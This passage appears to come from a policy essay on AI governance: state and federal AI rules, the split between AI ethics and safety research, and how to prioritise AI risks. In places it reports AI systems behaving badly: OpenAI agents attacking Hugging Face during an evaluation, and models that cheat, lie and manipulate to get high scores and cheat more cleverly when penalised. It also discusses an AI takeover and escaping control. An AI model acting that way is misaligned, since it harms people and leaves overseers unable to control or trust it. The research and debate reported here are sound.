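For the risks it does cover, the law mostly holds developers to their own promises. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write a framework that sets its own danger thresholds and describes its safeguards, and then comply with it. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the requirements. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The audits and incident reports make cheating easier to discover, but a developer that promises little can comply easily.

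The penalties are small compared with the possible gains from a race. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. In the game, this penalty would probably be far below 1. Bad publicity or the loss of customers may deter a company more. Only officials can enforce the Illinois law, because the bill gives private citizens no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

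California's ban on AI-only firing decisions keeps a person involved when an employer dismisses someone, which may catch an unfair or mistaken decision. But a manager can still replace a thousand workers with AI, so the ban does almost nothing for fairness in distribution.

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could pass their audits after very different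 tests, which makes it harder for either to know whether the other is being careful.

### After the November 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 but did not change any of these rules or the president's powers. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that existing executive orders on AI and a Justice Department task force on AI litigation remain in place.

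Passing a new federal law will still be difficult. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four more even if they were united. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House. The party isn't united, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one for banks.

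Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with a Democratic and a Republican author, was changing in late November. Lau and colleagues cite a report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, wanted it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes.

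Trahan has also drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. This would address Kolt's point about social costs more directly than a duty to publish a framework does.

Before the elections, the White House had asked Congress to replace much state regulation with a national framework. WilmerHale now considers a broad federal override of state laws unlikely, and Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. Wiblin hopes California will act as a stopgap, because he thinks the race between developers needs to be slower while their models are near human ability. He also suggests attaching money for the federal testing centre to a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. This would strengthen a weak institution without placing new duties on developers.

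### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

Many costs of regulation are about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. A large developer might therefore welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford, and the rule would concentrate power further.

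Illinois avoids most of this by requiring audits only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But that leaves a gap if a smaller company builds a dangerous model. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and as methods improve, models below that line will become more capable.

The charge is more serious for rules that restrict who can have powerful AI at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation", meaning measures such as licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing weights. They expect these measures to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

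They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If a few models served everyone, one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. If they are right, nonproliferation, a measure against misuse, would make the concentration of power worse.

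Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and accidents. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, to guard against biological attacks. Schools and hospitals can guard against cyber attacks by using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. These defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they do not depend on keeping a model secret.

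Their position is compatible with much of the law in Illinois. They recommend transparency from developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, because these measures help whatever AI turns out to be. They object to "extraordinary" intervention. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines the term more closely. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing model weights could meet all three criteria, while a duty to report incidents hardly meets any.

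However, resilience does not change the incentives in the race. If each skipped safeguard does 5 units of harm to the public and better defences reduce this to 2, the public is much better off, but both companies still skip the safeguards. Changing their choice requires a penalty or a binding agreement, and resilience is needed for the dangers that remain when a rule fails.

### Is it too early to regulate?

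Another objection is that lawmakers don't yet know enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to calculate them from.

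Early rules can also lock the wrong categories into law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that labelling a whole field such as hiring "high-risk" may be too broad, because it includes routine tasks like reading scanned forms as well as life-changing decisions. They also criticise laws that separate fully automated decisions from all others. California's ban on AI-only firing depends on this distinction. Such a rule may allow a manager to approve a hundred dismissals without reading them, yet prohibit a careful system with several human checks at other stages.

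*Radical Optionality* replies that delay has risks as well. Waiting for evidence is sensible if the first harms are likely to be small and reversible, but not if the first conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe, or if a few companies will have become too powerful to regulate by the time it arrives. Governments can also use the law to collect evidence, as Illinois does with incident reports, before they decide whether to restrict anything. Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of regulation.

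*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with past technologies, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show AI is like earlier inventions. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because it is more important not to slow down one's own defences when a technology is unusual. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

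Recent events also weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expect dangerous systems to fail in minor roles before anyone trusts them with important ones. But OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Gradual adoption offers little protection against harm that begins inside the developer, which is a reason for laws to cover internal use, as the Illinois law does.

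Resilience depends on capable institutions. Legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments have to act on the warnings they receive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has a poor record at this, and they suspect that restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

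## Has the division split the research field?

The widest gap among researchers who study AI's dangers is between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" in the narrow sense. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and ask who should be held responsible for them. Safety researchers mostly study alignment, the reliability of advanced systems and possible catastrophes. Studies have measured the gap by examining who writes papers with whom and how authors in each field treat the other field's ideas.

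### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". An AI model then removed papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

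Each paper's score was its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. About 45% were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and under 10% mixed. Authors received scores in the same way, based on all their papers.

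Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written a paper together, including only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of the links join authors on the same side. About half would if the sides were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to subject. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

One reason is that 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject. But under their rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because it would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. The study reports links between the two sides, so it must have sorted authors more loosely for the network count, perhaps by placing mixed authors on whichever side they wrote about more.

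Writing a paper together also makes two authors more likely to get the same label. If each has published two papers and one is joint, they share half the evidence for their labels. Some of the links between authors on the same side therefore come from the labelling method rather than a preference for similar colleagues.

The study also measures chains of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Carla, then Ana is two steps from Carla. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile, but when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 86.4%. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which some authors have many more co-authors than others.

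Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, which supports the idea of a gap. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent distance between the fields may come from ethics researchers being poorly connected to one another.

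Co-authorship is also only one form of contact, since people can read, cite and use each other's work without writing together. The study leaves out journals, company reports and papers that appeared only as preprints. Its two lists of terms put governance and misinformation under ethics, and misuse under safety, so it cannot show whether researchers have split along the lines of the five problems.

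### Four attitudes to the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field's ideas. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They used the two scores to classify each paper under one of four attitudes.

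| Attitude | Papers | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation: rejecting the other field's view of the problem | 32 | Exposes assumptions about what counts as evidence and whose voice counts | Personal attacks and caricature |
| Disengagement: not taking up the other field's positions | 3,373 | Leaves researchers free to concentrate on their own work | Disagreements go unexamined |
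| Coexistence: placing both sets of concerns side by side | 72 | Broad coalitions | Each side borrows the other's words without changing its practice |
| Bridging: working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements | 59 | Joint methods and proposals | Compromise weakens a position that deserved a hearing |

"Disengagement" covers 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores only show that engagement and integration are low, so the word may suggest more hostility than there is. Someone writing about filtering noisy data may simply have had no reason to discuss ethics. Still, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest only mention it in passing.

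About 1.5% of ethics papers confront safety research, compared with 0.3% of safety papers that confront ethics research. The ethics papers argue, for example, that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely to place the two sets of concerns side by side or to connect them.

These counts depend on judgements that people also find difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their initial agreement was moderate at best. Agreement rose after they read the AI model's reasons and changed some of their scores, but the later scores are not an independent check on the model.

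Both fields work on several of the same problems, often for different reasons:

- **Explaining a model's output.** Ethics researchers want a person whom a system has rejected to get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers look inside a model for ways to monitor and control it.
- **Testing.** Both complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what they claim to measure.
- **Human values.** Both study how to learn what people want and how to make a system follow it.
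- **Published model weights.** Ethics researchers ask who is liable for the results, and safety researchers ask who might misuse the model.

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, ways to appeal automated decisions, and methods that let affected people take part in design. Safety researchers study backdoors, agents that tamper with their own rewards, and what the world might look like after AGI.

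The two fields meet mostly over what AI should do, and much less often over methods for making it do so. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack or unusual inputs, a subject of about 20% of disengaged papers.

### Should alignment keep its distance from today's products?

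Some researchers have argued for keeping part of this distance. Shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (2022) warned in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* against equating alignment with the way companies use it. Developers were using alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive. Christiano feared that if people came to think this was what alignment meant, those frustrated by the products would turn against alignment itself.

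Christiano's definition leaves open what developers should want, so people can disagree about whether a model should produce sexual content or comment on politics and still agree that developers should be able to control their systems. He worked on alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, which he put at about 10–20% in total. He did not want disputes over what chatbots should say to weaken efforts to prevent it.

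A commenter on the post thought the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the commenter knew of at least one person who had bought powerful hardware to retrain the model. This anecdote shows how an unpopular product decision can lead people to acquire the means to avoid all safeguards.

Stephen Casper replied that he agreed with Christiano's warning but opposed any suggestion that work on extreme risks has little to do with self-driving cars, recommendation systems, bias or unemployment. He argued that safety researchers should care about such problems because present harms matter in themselves and because work on them produces tools, laws and precedents that people can adapt for more dangerous systems. He added that this work also makes allies of researchers who might otherwise become critics.

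Casper's argument about tools is strongest where the same failure can occur at different scales. A recommendation system has to infer what people want from their clicks, which is a small version of a central problem in alignment. Rules on discrimination also create legal definitions of harm, ways to seek redress and officials with experience of AI. Christiano accepted part of this, since he wanted to use existing systems to test alignment methods.

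But some tools do not transfer from one problem to another. A method for detecting whether a model is concealing information would do little for a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist, because that failure does not involve concealment. A reviewer who judged the method by its benefits for cars would reject useful work. This is a good reason for researchers to state exactly which problem they are trying to solve, but they need not avoid people who work on other problems.

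The two also disagreed about what was more likely to cause a backlash. Casper said it was "overwhelmingly clear" that safety researchers' neglect of present harms caused more hostility than inoffensive chatbots did, but his evidence was mainly conversations with people who felt dismissed. A commenter argued that many people who build AI regard bias researchers as scolds, so safety researchers would have more influence on builders if they kept their distance from bias researchers. Nobody in the exchange measured either effect. The higher rate of confrontation in ethics papers fits Casper's impression that safety research has many critics in the ethics field, but it does not explain why they became critics.

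### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Much of the hostility comes from the charge that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which disputes the charge, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a 2023 opinion piece for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender accused "AI doomers" of using junk science to focus the world on a fantasy. They wanted policymakers to study documented harms instead, including heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

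Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* offers one explanation of how talk of extinction might distract from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so if well-known scientists talk about extinction, journalists and legislators may follow. The article concedes that talk of extinction can also draw attention to AI safety in general. Whether present harms get less attention therefore depends on where the extra attention comes from. For example, if a parliamentary committee adds a hearing on extinction, victims of bias lose if it cancels a hearing on biased hiring software to make room, but not if it cancels one on airports.

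In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the charge that talk of extinction distracts from real harms as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. The second is that these effects draw attention away from those harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

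Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, since its success could have caused both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. These replies show that critics have not proved that there was a distraction, but they don't show that there was none. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

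News coverage gives the charge little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed reporting in 27 countries and found that societal risks, especially economic and political ones, received the most coverage. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks. Coverage is an incomplete test, though, because a small share of stories could still have a large influence on officials.

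### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on public opinion directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

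Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

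As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
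|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will appear to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant.

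The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, and its corrected P value of 0.051 only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment, which had no British participants. A difference between countries could explain this, but chance is a simpler explanation. Across all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them.

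The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage, because participants gave their ratings in the same survey that showed them the headlines.

A person can also raise both ratings at once, but a funder with a fixed budget can give more to one project only by giving less to another. Suppose a foundation has £10 million for work on AI and its trustees become more worried about extinction. They may move £3 million away from work on bias even if they are as worried about bias as before. Legislators' time is similarly limited. In both cases a small number of people decide, and they may pay more attention to scientists, donors and companies than to the public. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) bases the charge on how resources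 are allocated, not on what the public fears.

The record on policy is mixed. In October 2023, a few months after many leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The following month, the British summit on AI safety concentrated on extreme risks. In 2025 the British institute dropped bias, a present harm, from its focus, but its new priorities were not mainly about extinction.

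According to an article in TIME, audits, safety standards and human oversight of critical decisions would help with both kinds of harm. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might one day catch a model that evades human control. However, auditors have limited time and must still decide how much of it to spend on each test.

### What specialisation gains and costs

Finding hidden goals inside a model requires different training from studying how a welfare office treats people its software rejected, and few people could do both well. Separate communities can also pursue different approaches without first agreeing on a theory, which is useful when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore argue for joint work on particular problems and leave open whether the communities should merge.

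Separation wastes effort when people repeat work that others have already done. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field may rediscover the other's concepts without citing or learning from them, but they do not estimate how often this happens. Some repetition is useful, because a result is more credible when two groups reach it independently.

Differences in vocabulary make the repetition harder to notice. Ethics researchers tend to write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", though both want to understand how opaque systems work. The word "alignment" also causes confusion, because the two fields use it for different aims. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, while ethics research treats it as a problem of justice.

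The communities also disagree about what makes a result useful. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. That complaint is fair when a researcher is advising engineers, but misplaced when the proposed remedy is a law or a right of appeal, which no engineer could build into a model.

The most serious effect of the division is that no field takes responsibility for some problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engaged with the other field and dealt with the collective safety of many AI systems, such as the risk that agents fail together because they share a component. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust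 and private is harder than achieving either alone.

The fictional company could have this problem with the filter on its security agent. Suppose 80% of its honest customers write fluent English and 20% do not, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests from the fluent writers and 6% from the others. The safety team sees an overall false-alarm rate of 2% and approves the filter. The fairness team tests the agent's reports on software flaws, finds them equally accurate for everyone, and approves the agent. Both teams have done their jobs, but the filter is six times as likely to block an honest request if the customer does not write fluent English.

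Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks for such cases, which would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups equally in the same test. They also want conferences to run joint sessions and use reviewers from both fields. A shared benchmark would be useful if it reported the two results separately, because in a combined score a very strong result against jailbreaks could offset unequal treatment and hide the problem again. At the fictional company, the safety team could find the fault by breaking down its false alarms by customer group, even if the two teams disagreed about the risk of extinction.

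## Which problem should come first?

Joint work makes better use of the people already in the field, but a foundation with money for one more post, a student planning a career, and a minister with time for one bill each still have to choose a problem. To choose well, they need to know how large a risk each problem poses, how far extra work would reduce that risk, how much work other people already do on the problem, and how urgent it is.

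An enormous problem can still be a poor choice for the next researcher, either because nobody knows how to make progress on it or because thousands of people are already trying.

### A smaller risk that deserves the next researcher

Suppose there are two problems, and that a catastrophe from either would be equally bad. All the numbers are invented.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 4% |
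| Researchers now | 1,000 | 50 |
| Risk removed by doubling the researchers | 2 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Average removed by each newcomer | 0.002 points | 0.008 points |

Problem A is the larger risk, and doubling the work on it would cut that risk by a fifth, while doubling the work on problem B would cut B's risk by only a tenth. But doubling the work takes 1,000 more people for A and only 50 more for B, so each person who joins B removes four times as much risk as each person who joins A.

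That advantage shrinks as more people join B. Suppose each further doubling of the number of researchers on a problem removes the same number of points as the last. Once B has 200 researchers, it takes another 200 to remove the next 0.4 points, so each new researcher removes 0.002 points, no more than on A. If someone could reassign all 1,050 existing researchers, the best split would be 875 on A and 175 on B, because one more person would then achieve the same on either problem.

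The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much extra work would achieve, which is usually the least certain number. If doubling the work on B removed only 0.04 points, each new researcher would remove 0.0008 points, and the next one should join A.

Urgency can change the answer too. If B requires a treaty that rival states will sign only within the next two years, work on B may have to come first even if A is the better choice over a decade. But a student who needs three years of training cannot help with a danger that arrives in two, and should prepare for a later one.

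### How much work is already under way?

In the example, B came first because few people were working on it. Such numbers are hard to find for the real problems. Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers instead of people or money, and sorted them into safety and ethics instead of the five problems. The Associated Press figures for the American and British testing institutes are total budgets, which cover work on several problems.

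Companies publish little about their spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. That is a substantial amount, but the estimate covers one safeguard at one company, and the monitors look for data theft as well as deception by the model.

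None of these figures reliably shows what share of money or staff goes to each of the five problems. Even with full access to company accounts, someone would have to decide how to classify the work. An engineer who cuts a training computer off from the internet protects it from thieves and also contains the model. A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions is working on alignment in Christiano's sense and also improving the product. Anyone who calls a problem neglected should therefore explain which work they counted.

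### A survey of 272 experts

There is more evidence about the size of the risks, although it consists of opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in universities, companies, government and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

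The experts considered the 24 risks in the domain taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues. For each risk they rated, they assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks.

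| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The first figure for misalignment, 17%, is the 9% plus the reported fall of 8 points. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

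Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The order near the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8%, so they overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues also calculated each risk's average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. The top risk scored 3.49 and the fifth, false information, scored 3.44.

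Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it, while 23.5% chose power centralisation and 22.1% chose disinformation. The panel did not agree on which problem should come first, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that developers have weak incentives to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people. This is a reason to give governance some priority, whichever danger is largest.

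### What the survey can and cannot rank

The financial threshold for a catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, only about 0.12% of what the world produced in 2017. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks may already cause more damage than that every year. Even at the higher threshold, a very bad wave of fraud could count as a catastrophe without threatening civilisation.

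The survey also counts all disasters above the threshold equally, so it would rank a 20% chance of one that kills 1 million people far above a 1% chance of one that kills 8 billion. But the first risk amounts to 200,000 expected deaths and the second to 80 million, which is 400 times as many. Someone who puts misalignment first because it could kill everyone can therefore accept all the panel's percentages and still reject the survey's ranking.

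The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned model or an accident. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen fits both of the top two risks, and one that uses hacking to escape control fits both "dangerous capabilities" and misalignment. The highest figure in the table therefore belongs partly to alignment and partly to misuse, and the survey doesn't show how to divide it.

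Combining the figures is also a mistake because the risks overlap. If 24 separate risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against such inferences because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own fields, so they knew the subject, but people often study a danger because it already worries them. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163, so some comparisons are between a small group's views and a much larger group's.

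The percentages are the panel's beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so their figures do not show that the panel was wrong.

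The survey's most important omission for anyone choosing where to work is how effective particular remedies would be. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organisations should divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. In the invented example, that rule would put 750 researchers on A and 300 on B. This is too many on B, because the rule does not account for how little each doubling of effort achieves there.

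In the experts' estimates, mitigations cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. This may mean that races are easier to stop than concentrations of power. It may also reflect differences in the policies the experts imagined, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence. Any experts who imagined governments and companies cooperating had already assumed away much of the race.

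### The case for misalignment

In November 2026, Christiano gave three Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military.

The best argument for putting misalignment first is that a takeover by misaligned AI systems could be permanent. A country can rebuild its computer networks after an attack, and voters can later raise a tax that is too low. But if AI systems took control and kept it, people could no longer solve any of the other problems.

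Christiano also thinks recent evidence makes a takeover more plausible. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, he argues that training produces models that try to get high scores, and that they increasingly do so by cheating, lying and manipulating people. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 developed in nearly the same way as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

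Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, since he doesn't expect them to take the fastest route, but thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He concedes that no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports any particular number. His 2022 estimate of a 10–20% risk of irreversible catastrophe was for the total risk, not the risk on the fastest route, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far his view has changed.

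The Delphi panel ranked misalignment below several other risks, but its last round took place eight months before the Hugging Face attack. Even so, the attack is weak evidence that agents would try to rule, since Christiano lists the ambition to rule among the things missing from it.

The main objection to this order is that the next researcher may be more useful working on something other than the largest danger. Christiano himself thinks that developers cannot yet rely on any of the existing fixes. His proposals include transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slower development, which are all forms of governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about misaligned superintelligence, goes further, calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Both consider misalignment the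 largest danger, but much of the work they recommend is political.

Technical research still matters on this view, because a slowdown helps only if people use the extra time. Christiano's main job is to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail.

### Why governments start with misuse and security

Government policy often follows a different order. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early access to advanced models after a scare over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. TechTarget argues that cyber attacks and weapons get attention quickly because they are easier to identify and fit the responsibilities of existing agencies. Bias, job losses and concentrated power rarely have a single point of failure or one body clearly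 responsible for them.

This order has better reasons behind it than administrative convenience. Criminals and hostile states already exist, and officials can defend a hospital against them without a theory of AI systems' goals. Security also protects alignment research from tampering. The Delphi panel gives this order some support, because its experts placed weapons and cyberattacks near the top for severity and first among their concerns.

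But more people already work on the problems that fit existing agencies. A government that always starts with what its agencies know how to do will keep adding staff to the same problems, even when a new person would achieve more elsewhere. Agencies might reply that their experience makes each new person more effective. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between cyber attacks, where defenders can test their fixes, and rare weapons that nobody has used yet.

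Securing a model against outsiders also doesn't stop its owner from using it badly. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the Delphi study and runs the technical side of a company that sells AI governance software, told TechTarget that even a perfectly secure model might be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire. His company would gain from wider regulation, but his example is sound, because a recruitment system can resist every attack and still reject people unfairly.

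### Power as the first concern

People who put power and distribution first can also argue that the harm could be permanent. A small group that seized control with AI's help could keep it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that danger to arrive before a takeover by AI alone. Even without a coup, concentrated power may become harder to undo each year. One Delphi expert called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because the companies and states that develop AI are often best placed to collect the benefits and strengthen their lead.

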